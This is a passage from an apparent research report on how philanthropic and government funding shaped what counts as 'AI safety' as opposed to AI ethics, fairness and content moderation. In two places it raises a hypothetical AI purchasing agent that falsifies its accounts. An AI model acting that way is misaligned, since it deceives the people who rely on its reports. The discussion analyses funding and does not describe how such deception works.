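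The earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), covers the topics of peer-reviewed safety research. In November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases for AI papers that used a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" and mentioned a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. They found 2,666 papers, plus 117 more by following references from 11 influential ones. They kept 383 after screening, which required a paper to state a need for safe AI and offer something useful beyond a single application.

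The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that makes errors because some of its training examples are mislabeled. The next largest dealt with the lack of monitoring. Unsafe exploration and changes in data, two of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, each had their own group. The smallest of the eight groups was "undesirable behavior", which includes research on corrigibility, a concern on which MIRI helped found the field.

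The search helped produce that result. "Robust" is a common word in engineering, so searching for it brings in research on classifiers by people who may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. The databases also leave out nearly all preprints and the forums where much of the narrow kind of safety research appears, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. A search of the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing alignment research, would have produced a very different ranking.

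One review that argues for a more inclusive field set out to show that AI safety is broader than existential risk, and it found a great deal of safety research that does not depend on that concern. But its search terms do not include "fair", "bias" or "privacy", so the definition it started from would miss most research on discrimination.

The review still counts against any claim that existential-risk funders created AI safety research as a whole, because engineers were publishing on safe and robust AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. The funders may have changed which part of that research people mean by "AI safety research".

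The three publication studies would sort the same work differently. Imagine five pieces of research:

| Research | Roytburg and Miller | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias in hiring software, at FAccT | Ethics | Ethics | Probably absent |
| "AI governance" through control of computing power, at AIES | Ethics | Ethics | Probably absent |
| Interpretability of a language model, at AIES | Safety | Ethics | Probably absent |
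| A classifier that tolerates wrong labels, in an engineering journal | Absent | Safety, if the earlier review had included it | Safety |
| Corrigibility, on a forum only | Absent | Absent | Absent |

An existential-risk funder would be most likely to pay for the second, third and fifth papers. Only one study's criteria would classify any of those three as safety research, and then only the interpretability paper. All three studies found real patterns in the literature, but none measured which work the funders treated as safety research.

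### How a community reproduces itself

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the community instead of its papers. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four activities that keep it going:

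- **Forums and career advice**, through which newcomers find the community and then jobs in it.
- **Forecasting** of how and when advanced AI will arrive.
- **Research papers** on AI safety.
- **Prize competitions**, in which a sponsor sets a question and pays for the best answers.

A hypothetical computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and goes to work for a company that builds language models. The student reads safety papers on the AI safety community's forums in the evenings but never applies for a grant. If this path is typical, funders may have more influence through campus groups and career advice than through calls for proposals.

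Members carry these ideas into jobs across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed and several co-authors worked, says this dispersal ensures that the community will continue to have a voice in debates about AI. Ahmed and colleagues also describe how the FTX Future Fund's money strengthened and expanded the community in 2022. They found that the community remained strong after the fund collapsed, so it did not depend on that one donor.

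The study has no comparison group. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics in depth, although it also has conferences, mentors, papers and donors. Nearly every academic field recruits students and teaches them which questions matter. To show that AI safety is unusually closed, or that money made it so, someone would have to study both communities in the same way.

The paper also takes a critical standpoint. The bibliography dblp lists it in a special issue called "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power". According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. This standpoint does not make the paper's description of the community wrong, and people inside the community would probably recognise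 most of it. But some readers have drawn conclusions that the paper cannot support. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, for example, cites it for the causal claim that the community's culture "drives much of today's research" and policymaking.

### What researchers report about money

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers directly about funding, though on a narrower subject. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 to find out why people who work on AI safety and ethics so rarely run studies with human participants, such as interviews or experiments.

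Respondents rated how much each barrier had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly). Lack of time scored highest at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Difficulty finding participants scored 1.8 and difficulty finding collaborators 1.7, while worries about careers and publication scored about 1.

Lack of funding scored 2.1 among technical researchers, 2.2 among those who study AI together with its social setting, and 2.6 among governance researchers, but the differences were not statistically significant. Technical researchers might be expected to feel the shortage less if AI safety funding strongly favoured them. However, the survey asked only about research with human participants, and a technical researcher with a generous grant for computing power may still have no money to pay volunteers.

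The interviews suggest that funding could shape researchers' methods even when no rule excludes a subject. One researcher designed an experiment, costing about $300,000, on how people's brains respond to working with AI, but could not run it after losing a major grant. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. A funder that offers many small, quick grants will get more computational papers, whatever topics are eligible.

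Other answers suggest influences besides funders. Several junior researchers said that advisers or institutions had discouraged them from working with human subjects. Technical researchers preferred human methods less than sociotechnical researchers did, and collaborated least across disciplines. Participants overall saw less advantage in human methods for future risks. This makes sense, since researchers cannot interview people harmed by a system that does not exist yet. Researchers who turn to future AI therefore have a reason to give up fieldwork even without a grant for doing so.

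The disciplines largely agreed about how serious four risks were, including human extinction, and 77 of the 93 participants identified with more than one research area. These results suggest much less division than the publication studies do, but Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the two sides together. People who want nothing to do with the other side would mostly have stayed away. Even so, one governance researcher felt that the conference leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence".

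### Accounts of fitting work to a funder

The most direct evidence would be a researcher who admits to rewriting a project to fit a call, or a grantmaker who saw it happen. Bo and colleagues found neither, but came close a few times. A doctoral student described trying to "shoehorn in" the questions that mattered to them while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research, but they did this to satisfy an adviser rather than a funder. A technical researcher suggested that studies of how people use computers might appeal more to the safety community after "aesthetically changing" the vocabulary and stated motives, though this relabelling would be for colleagues. An interviewee who reviews grants had seen promising movement towards including sociotechnical research.

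Bo and colleagues argue that calls for proposals on technical topics discourage researchers from writing human-centred ones. They cite OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project of Britain's AI Security Institute as examples. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing who applied to different calls.

Researchers have complained more openly about funders' influence inside AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". It also quotes a 2024 paper by interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, which gives a drier explanation of why language researchers have taken up interpretability: "Students need advisors.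 Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the outlet had little to gain by publishing complaints about grantmakers.

These remarks are about which safety topic becomes fashionable. None of these people describes changing a project on fairness into one on catastrophe to win a grant. The clearest first-hand account of money influencing someone's choice of subject is still from the professor who told Taillandier and colleagues that he avoided AI safety to protect his funding.

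The lack of researchers admitting to relabelling projects is weak evidence that the practice is rare, because those who do it have good reason not to mention it while the grant still funds them. The Future of Life Institute warned against the practice in 2015, which suggests that the temptation is real.

### Why separation does not identify a cause

Suppose that the gap in co-authorship is as wide as Roytburg and Miller believe. Several causes other than philanthropic grants would produce the same pattern:

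- **Training.** Computer scientists learn to define a measurable objective and improve on it. Many ethics researchers come from law, philosophy or the social sciences, where a reduction to one number may look like a mistake.
- **Employers.** The most advanced models are inside companies, and researchers who want to study them often take jobs there. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of publications influenced which projects people were willing to start.
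- **Venues.** Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months. People who publish on forums instead will not meet the people who publish at FAccT.
- **Belief and temperament.** Someone who expects AI to surpass people within two years will choose different problems, and probably different friends, from someone who thinks the idea is marketing.

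Ordinary specialisation may account for much of the remaining separation between safety and ethics researchers. Computer vision researchers probably write mostly with one another too, and nobody attributes their separation from speech researchers to a foundation. None of the publication studies compares safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring fields, so it is impossible to tell how much of the separation is unusual.

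The studies also cannot compare the years of heavy funding with an earlier period. The first large safety grants were in 2015, but the papers in Roytburg and Miller's study begin in 2020, and the two ethics conferences that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used began in 2018. A division between the communities could also have influenced the funding, rather than the reverse, since a funder that finds two separate communities may choose one of them.

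Adjusting for other possible causes, such as training, would not necessarily solve the problem, because funders also pay for training. A study that compared only researchers with the same training would leave out any effect funders had by deciding who got trained.

### A design that could isolate funding

The best study would compare researchers who narrowly won funding in a large grant competition with those who narrowly missed it. Reviewers usually score proposals, and those just above and below the cut-off hardly differ. Following both groups for several years before and after the decision could show whether winning changed what they worked on.

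Imagine 200 researchers close to the line, half just above it and half just below. Before the competition, both halves devote 30% of their papers to present harms. Three years later the figure is 20% for the winners and 28% for the losers. The losers' two-point fall is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the grant is a fall of eight points:

(20 − 30) − (28 − 30) = −8

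The study would also have to distinguish changes in what researchers study from changes in how they describe it. Readers who did not know who had won the grant could judge the papers by their methods and data, with the titles, abstracts and introductions removed. If the winners' introductions discussed catastrophe more than before but their experiments stayed the same, the grant would have changed only how they described their work.

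This would need more cases than the Future of Life Institute's 37 awards in 2015 provide. Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call might be large enough, but the funder would have to share its scores and rejected applications, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement. The rejected applicants would also have to be people who did not quickly get similar funding elsewhere, which is hard to ensure when a few funders share advisers and pass applications to one another.

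Comparing winners with losers cannot show how a call affects researchers who decide not to apply. To measure that, a funder could randomly assign universities to receive one of two versions of a call. One would require relevance to global catastrophic risk, as Coefficient Giving's governance call did, and the other would accept research on any serious harm from AI. If the narrow version attracted fewer proposals about discrimination, its wording would be discouraging researchers from proposing those projects. If it attracted the same projects with an added paragraph about catastrophe, researchers would be relabelling them. The funder would have to be willing to fund good proposals of both kinds, or the experiment would waste applicants' time.

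The collapse of FTX cut off grants for reasons unrelated to anyone's research, which allows a rougher test that needs no funder's cooperation. A study could compare researchers who had relied on FTX money with similar researchers funded by others, and see whether the first group moved away from AI safety. The release of ChatGPT would have affected both groups, so a difference between them would still be some evidence of the funding's effect.

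## Fairness, present harms and content moderation, and who paid for them

Researchers who did not meet the existential-risk funders' criteria could look for money elsewhere. In January 2017 several donors announced a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, more than four times what the Future of Life Institute had offered in its first call. LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, each promised $10 million, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). The Knight Foundation added $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta added $1 million each.

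The fund became the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab ran together. The initiative aimed for AI to uphold "social values of fairness, human autonomy, and justice". It concentrated on "near-term arenas": AI in courts and public administration, the quality of information online, and how people interact with autonomous systems such as self-driving cars.

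The fund's first grants totalled $7.6 million, of which $5.9 million went to the two host centres. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* lists seven other recipients. AI Now, a research institute in New York, would study bias, data collection and healthcare. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge would work on interpretability, which a new European data protection law had made urgent. FAT ML would hold a research conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, which later grew into FAccT, one of the two conferences from which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew their ethics papers. Philanthropy therefore helped to build AI ethics as well as AI safety.

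Both groups of funders also thought they were starting almost from nothing. Martin Tisné of Luminate, the Omidyar organisation that later held the $10 million share, recalled that in 2016 the field of AI ethics "hadn't taken shape at all". Karnofsky wrote much the same that year about the risks of advanced AI.

Tisné was speaking to Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), who evaluated the Initiative at the end of its funding. They found that it had awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees, by three routes:

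| Route | Awards | Total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual grants to the two host centres | 5 | $14.48 million | 62% |
| Grants found through the organisers' networks | 29 | $8.09 million | 35% |
| Open call on AI and the news, 2019 | 7 | $0.75 million | 3% |

Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* stated at the start that no open call was planned. Outsiders with good projects therefore had little chance of competing for most of this money, whether they worked on biased software or on alignment. The organisers mostly chose people they or the host centres already knew, so they did not need a rule against research on catastrophe.

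Etulain and colleagues concluded that by 2022 more institutions and people were working under the label of AI ethics, and that the Initiative had fuelled this growth. A quarter of grantees linked their work to specific changes in policy or company practice. The evaluators relied on documents, a survey and 30 interviews, so they could not estimate how much of this would have happened without the money.

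### Grants to the field's critics

Timnit Gebru, whom Google had pushed out in 2020, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) a year later to study AI's effects on marginalised groups. DAIR initially raised $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League received at least $1.9 million from a similar group of funders. The two women's earlier research on racial and gender bias in facial recognition had helped persuade Amazon and IBM to pull back from the technology.

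The foundations continued to fund DAIR. Ford gave $1.1 million in 2023 (*Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*) and another $1.25 million in 2025 (*General Support*). MacArthur gave $800,000 in 2025 (*The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*). A joint foundation fund gave $500,000 in 2026, bringing the total DAIR has raised to at least $7.3 million.

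A search under "AI safety" would miss these grants. Ford filed its 2023 grant under "Civil and Human Rights" and "Technology". The Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) describes nearly $500,000 for the two organisations as money to combat bias in AI.

The same is true in Europe. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) identified 41 foundations that already supported the fund's grantees. Few explicitly addressed AI's effects on society, and grantees mostly got funding through programmes on democracy, human rights and social justice. A funder's AI total can therefore leave out much of what it spends on AI's present harms. Grantees working in Spain and Poland found funding harder to get than those in Germany.

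### The pledges of 2023

In November 2023 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Open Society, announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. They organised the funding around five priorities that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, had set out: protecting democracy and rights, using AI for public benefit, empowering workers, making AI companies accountable, and developing international rules. Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* mentions work on racial, social and economic bias, disinformation and monopoly.

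The $200 million figure is hard to interpret because the foundations described it differently and did not say which years it covered. Ford described the foundations as "collectively contributing" the money, whereas MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* describes them as "already investing" it. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* also describes the money as invested. The foundations had committed much of it, perhaps all, before the announcement.

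Harris announced the pledge around the time of the British government's AI safety summit, where she challenged the organisers' emphasis on existential risk. According to Tech Policy Press, she described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes and asked, "is that not existential for her?" In their own, less combative announcement, the foundations said they wanted to address "existing harms and emerging challenges together", and they counted threats to national and international security among AI's harms.

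Omidyar Network went further the next month, with $30 million that would prioritise immediate risks over existential ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). It had commissioned focus groups, whose members wanted to address racial bias, deepfakes and intellectual property first. Early recipients included a technology institute run by the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, and Humane Intelligence, which audits AI systems. The Collective Intelligence Project also received funding for "Alignment Assemblies", forums to give the public a say, whose name included a term that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had popularised.

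Yet Omidyar Network also took extreme risks seriously. In *Bending Generative AI's Trajectory Toward a Responsible Technology Future*, published in September 2023, it wanted to steer AI away from "both current and extreme harms" and named bioweapons alongside discrimination. It warned, about as urgently as any of the existential-risk funders at the time, that society had only two or three years before AI models became too sophisticated and too embedded to audit.

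### Humanity AI

The largest promise came in 2025, when ten foundations formed Humanity AI and committed $500 million over five years. Six of them had joined the 2023 pledge. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five priorities: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The foundations' examples of security ranged "from driverless cars to automated decisions about credit and lending". A biased loan decision therefore counts as a security problem for Humanity AI, although it would fail the relevance test in Open Philanthropy's governance call.

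Judging by the named grants, most of the pledged $500 million has not yet been awarded. The total in Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* includes $10 million that the coalition had only set aside for a future call. The coalition had awarded $8 million: $500,000 each to ten organisations, including AI Now, DAIR and the Partnership on AI, and $3 million for public discussions about AI, starting in libraries. MacArthur separately gave $10 million in grants that it aligned with the coalition's aims, including $2 million for AI Now to expand its work on national security (MacArthur Foundation, *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*).

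Together with the $10 million for the call, that makes $28 million, less than 6% of the $500 million total. The true figure is higher if the other partners have made aligned grants of their own, because the total includes their individual giving as well as the shared fund.

The call opened on 10 September 2026 and closed on 21 October, according to Humanity AI (2026). It offered $75,000 to $1 million for work in the United States on education, labour and the economy, or the humanities, arts and culture. It did not cover democracy or security, the two priorities closest to most research on AI's harms.

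Projects also had to be "community-led", meaning the people most affected by the technology set the goals and lead the work. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* excluded projects that mainly taught people to use AI, promoted particular AI tools, or did research "without advancing community leadership and action".

The five imaginary teams that applied to Open Philanthropy in 2025 would have done no better here. The teams studying medical chatbots, hate speech and computing power match none of the three subjects. The project on the deceptive purchasing agent is research with no community behind it. The hiring audit would not qualify as described either, because measuring bias is research. It could qualify if the team handed the project to a trade union that would use the results to bargain over hiring software.

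### Whether these categories exclude catastrophic risk

| Programme | Work it favoured | Place of catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, 2017 | Fairness, autonomy and justice in near-term uses | Not mentioned |
| Ten foundations, 2023 | Rights, public benefit, workers, accountability, international rules | Not mentioned, though security threats are |
| Omidyar Network, 2023 | Public participation, jobs, regulation | Recognised, but ranked below immediate harms |
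| Humanity AI call, 2026 | Community-led work on education, labour or culture | Fundable only if it fits one of those subjects |

None of these funders had a clause like Open Philanthropy's, which excluded governance work without major relevance to global catastrophe. They excluded work through their choice of topics and, in 2017, through personal networks. The effect on applicants could still be the same. A proposal to monitor data centres for dangerous training runs was ineligible under Humanity AI's call, just as a hiring audit was under Open Philanthropy's.

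The broader programmes left room for more kinds of work. The MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* programme supports evaluation, auditing and accountability for AI, and the foundation is exploring how AI relates to national security and geopolitics. Someone who audits whether models can help people make biological weapons could fit that description, though MacArthur does not currently accept unsolicited proposals. MacArthur has also funded work on catastrophic risk, including the nuclear policy work that Muehlhauser took as his model.

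Some work could satisfy both sides. For example, a union project to prepare members for AI that replaces most office jobs within a few years would be community-led work on labour. It might also pass Open Philanthropy's relevance test, which counted rapid and irreversible disruption of society as a possible catastrophe.

These foundations made little use of the name "AI safety". Their programmes' titles refer to ethics, governance, the public interest and humanity, although MacArthur does write that auditing "ensures safety", using the word in its broad sense. A fairness researcher with a grant from them had no reason to call the work AI safety, so the existential-risk funders faced little competition for the label from other foundations.

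### Safety on online platforms

Technology companies used "safety" in another sense long before chatbots. The teams that remove abuse, fraud and illegal material from online platforms are usually called "trust and safety" teams. They write rules about what users may post, build software to find violations, and decide whether to delete a post, suspend an account or call the police.

Platforms pay for most content moderation themselves, as an operating expense, but some of it is jointly funded. Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to give platforms free, open-source software. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* reports $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, while François, in *Launching ROOST*, puts the initial funding at $28 million. Either figure is about what the Future of Life Institute gave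 in grants on all subjects that year.

ROOST focused first on child safety. Its tools would identify, review and report child sexual abuse material, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025). ROOST has since released Osprey, a tool for investigating abuse as it happens, which the social network Bluesky uses.

Foundations have paid for related work. Several grantees of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative told Etulain and colleagues that they had helped improve information on Twitter, Google and Facebook, or protect users of the commenting service Disqus. Omidyar Network lists trust and safety among its long-term interests.

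Chatbots gave AI developers a content moderation problem like the one social networks already had. A social network can delete a threatening message after a user posts it, but a chatbot may write the threat itself, so its developer has to stop the text from appearing at all. In what they commonly call "safety training", developers train the model on examples of requests it should refuse. They often also run separate classifiers, commonly called "safety filters", to check what users ask and what the model answers. The forbidden subjects are much like those in a platform's rules, and include fraud, harassment, self-harm and the sexual abuse of children. Chatbot companies also prohibited help with biological and chemical weapons, which platforms had worried about less.

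An "unsafe" answer can therefore be a racial slur, a fake message from a bank or a recipe for nerve gas. Of these, existential-risk funders care mainly about the nerve gas recipe, but they also worry about failures unrelated to refusal. For example, an AI purchasing agent that falsifies its accounts would fail an alignment researcher's test even if it passed a content moderator's by refusing to write slurs.

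Partnerships, as well as products, have begun to combine the two meanings of "AI safety". Mila, the Quebec AI institute, announced a partnership with ROOST on open-source "AI safety", starting with the safety of young people. Mila's founder, the scientist Yoshua Bengio, has warned of catastrophe from AI. Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy issued the 2026 call on misaligned AI, was a founding partner of ROOST.

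### Why existential-risk funders left this work to others

Open Philanthropy's three tests may explain why it treated content moderation as others' responsibility. Most harmful posts do far less damage than a global catastrophe would, so the work scores low on importance. It also looks less neglected, because platforms face pressure from advertisers, users and regulators. And people write most of the offending posts, so researchers learn little from a better filter about whether an advanced AI system would pursue a goal of its own.

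The argument from neglectedness has weakened since companies began cutting back. Platformer cites Meta's decision to stop using some automated systems that had found harassment and misinformation. ROOST exists partly because smaller platforms could not afford good tools, a gap that a funder looking for neglected work might have noticed.

For fairness research, neglectedness explains even less of the original decision. If Tisné remembered 2016 correctly, AI ethics was then about as undeveloped as research on catastrophic risk, and the $27 million fund did not yet exist. Importance must have been the main reason, since a funder looking for effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would have passed over research on biased software even if nobody else was paying for it.

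Later the two tests led to the same conclusion. Campos and Schiff write that AI ethics has been unusually successful at getting policymakers' attention for such a young subject, and that government strategies routinely include long sections on it. A funder that looks for what others miss would see that success as a reason to put its money elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy's uncertainty would also have counted against fairness regulation. In 2020 it did not know whether speeding up AI development in general would do good or harm, so it could not easily have judged the value of a rule that slowed development.

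The methods overlap more than the remits do:

- **Red-teaming** means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. Omidyar Network paid Humane Intelligence to expand such work, and five of the 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call were about attacking models.
- **Auditing** is central to MacArthur's programme. Third-party audits of frontier companies were also on the list in Open Philanthropy's governance call.
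- **Interpretability** can help a rejected borrower understand a decision, as the lawyers and engineers in Cambridge hoped, or help a developer detect a lie.
- **Classifiers** find hateful posts on a social network. With different training data they can find requests for help with a weapon.

A team that builds a good classifier could sell it to a social network and then adapt it for an existential-risk funder with most of the code unchanged. In the grant application, the team would have to use different examples and explain why the harm could become catastrophic.

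### How the two funding streams compare

Any comparison has to leave out money for using AI. In October 2026, for example, the OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes groups exploring how AI might support local journalism or help people get services. Some of these groups may study AI's harms, but that is not the programme's main purpose. Schmidt's earlier gifts for AI in science belong in the same category.

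| Period | Existential-risk funders | Foundations concerned with present harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 2023 | $330 million from Open Philanthropy | Over $200 million from ten foundations |
| 2025 | About $525 million from the five main funders | About $100 million a year promised by Humanity AI |
| 2026 | About $1 billion forecast from Coefficient Giving | The same $100 million a year |

In 2023, existential-risk funders gave about $5 for every $3 given by foundations concerned with present harms. By 2025 the ratio was roughly five to one, and if the forecast for Coefficient Giving is right, its grants alone will bring the ratio to ten to one in 2026. Foundations concerned with present harms appear to have increased their giving, but existential-risk funders increased theirs much faster.

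These ratios are rough. The $525 million includes some grants on subjects other than AI. The foundations' column leaves out most grants filed under democracy or human rights, as well as gifts outside the coalitions, such as the $30 million that Knight promised in 2023 for an institute on technology ethics at Georgetown University. It also counts promises from Humanity AI, many of whose grants are for art, education and public discussion, as money already paid out. Coefficient Giving's funding spans both columns. Its 2026 call on global health and wellbeing offered grants of up to $10 million each for work on AI's effects on health and incomes, according to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026).

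The funding gap is probably widest in research. Open Philanthropy spent $157 million on technical safety research in 2025. The foundations have no comparable programme for technical work on fairness, and much of their funding goes to advocacy, journalism and policy analysis. Humanity AI's only open call turned away projects that were purely research. A computer scientist who studies bias may find these foundations more sympathetic than Open Philanthropy, but may not find it much easier to get funding for a doctoral student.

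Yet research in that scientist's field continued. Roytburg and Miller found slightly more ethics papers than safety papers at the same conferences. Their choice of keywords slightly inflates the ethics count, but a severely underfunded field would not have produced nearly as many papers as safety did. Universities, companies and public research agencies presumably paid for much of the work, as they do in most of computer science.

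Content moderation isn't starved of funding either, but its funding is precarious. The companies that pay for it can stop when their owners change their minds, and $28 million for shared tools would not replace what a large platform can cut in a single decision. Fairness research has steadier support from foundations, which fund it under other names and with much less money than existential-risk funders now spend on AI safety.

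## Which definitions governments and international bodies adopted

Governments can spread a definition of AI safety much further than foundations can, because they write laws as well as grant calls. But they have not settled on one, and both Britain and the United States changed their official terms within two years of choosing them.

### A joint programme at the National Science Foundation

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, invited proposals on "learning-enabled systems", meaning systems with machine-learning components. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme and filed it under its focus area for risks from advanced AI. The grant would have covered a quarter of the $20 million the NSF planned to spend over two years. The NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards.

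NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) gave five examples of what safety could mean: robustness, reliability under uncertainty, resilience to rare extreme events, safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings, and reliability when people make mistakes. The list did not include fairness, but it was open-ended, and the call named criminal justice, healthcare and finance as suitable settings. Applicants had to define a safety property precisely and show how they would test for it, but they did not have to link it to catastrophe. A team could perhaps have proposed a guarantee that a bail-risk tool's error rates would stay similar across races when a new county adopted it.

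Some of the NSF's wording resembles Open Philanthropy's. The NSF's examples of undesirable behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", two years before Open Philanthropy made "competent violations" an eligibility criterion. The NSF also ruled out work that improved safety mainly by raising ordinary accuracy, much as Open Philanthropy later ruled out research on hallucination in one area of its technical call. The two funders differed on security, as the NSF excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, while Open Philanthropy's 2025 call encouraged it.

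The NSF ran the peer review and chose the winners. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read unattributed reviews, but their employees could not take part in any proposal. The two funders therefore probably influenced the definition earlier, while the partners were planning the programme. Even so, much of the work requested in the call was conventional engineering.

### "Frontier AI" at Bletchley Park

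Britain held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), acknowledged that "AI safety" had no universally agreed definition. It used the term in the broad sense, to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These harms could be deliberate or accidental, could be physical, psychological or economic, and could affect one person or the whole world.

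The much narrower agenda focused on misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. The government wrote that existing international processes and national policies could best address bias, misinformation and mass automation.

CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* notes that British officials pointed to discussions already under way in the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, argued that nobody in those discussions had done in-depth work "solely on the Frontier". Her argument is close to Open Philanthropy's neglectedness test. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* replies that plenty of well-resourced organisations already worked on frontier and catastrophic risks. Both could be right, since Donelan was talking about international forums and AlgorithmWatch about organisations in the field.

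The term "frontier AI" had two prominent sources that summer. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used it for foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are broadly trained and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several research groups concerned with existential risk, and they thanked Karnofsky and Muehlhauser for feedback. One of those groups, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, wrote in a memo that it had presented the paper to the prime minister's AI advisers. The centre's main funder was the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

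The same month, four AI companies launched an industry body with its own definition. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes that definition.

| Definition | Range of tasks | Compared with today's best models | Has to be potentially dangerous? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Broad | No fixed comparison, though being state of the art is a first clue | Yes |
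| Four AI companies, July 2023 | "A wide variety of tasks" | More capable | No |
| UK government, October 2023 | "A wide variety of tasks" | As capable or more capable | No |

The government's wording is closest to the companies'. It also includes models as capable as today's best, which partly addresses an earlier objection from Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, that "frontier model" was a moving target that left existing models out. The government credited both civil society and corporate definitions, so the wording alone doesn't show that funders supplied the idea. These sources also overlap, because people at three AI companies helped write the paper.

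Anderljung and colleagues wrote that society should urgently address the risks of current systems and that rules for frontier models would complement those efforts.

### Who advised the British government

The UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce, a small research unit within the technology department, had close ties to people and organisations that existential-risk funders supported. According to its first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), Paul Christiano sat on its advisory board. Its partners included the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and ARC Evals, a testing group within Christiano's organisation. The Center for AI Safety had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022.

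Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reports that David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who helped plan the taskforce's work, had personally received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. Some of the article's other connections are weaker. Its case about the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio rests partly on an Open Philanthropy grant that Krueger, Bengio's former student, had helped Bengio's institute obtain.

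National security was better represented on the advisory board than alignment. Three of its first seven members were the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), a deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security. The taskforce also hired people with other priorities. Just before the summit, the UK government announced that it had recruited Jade Leung, a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on evaluating social harms. The government took comments for its discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, from both Christiano and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of many claims about extinction.

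### The letter against the summit's scope

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in an open letter that it was "a missed opportunity". The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated the letter with Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla, AI Now and the AFL-CIO.

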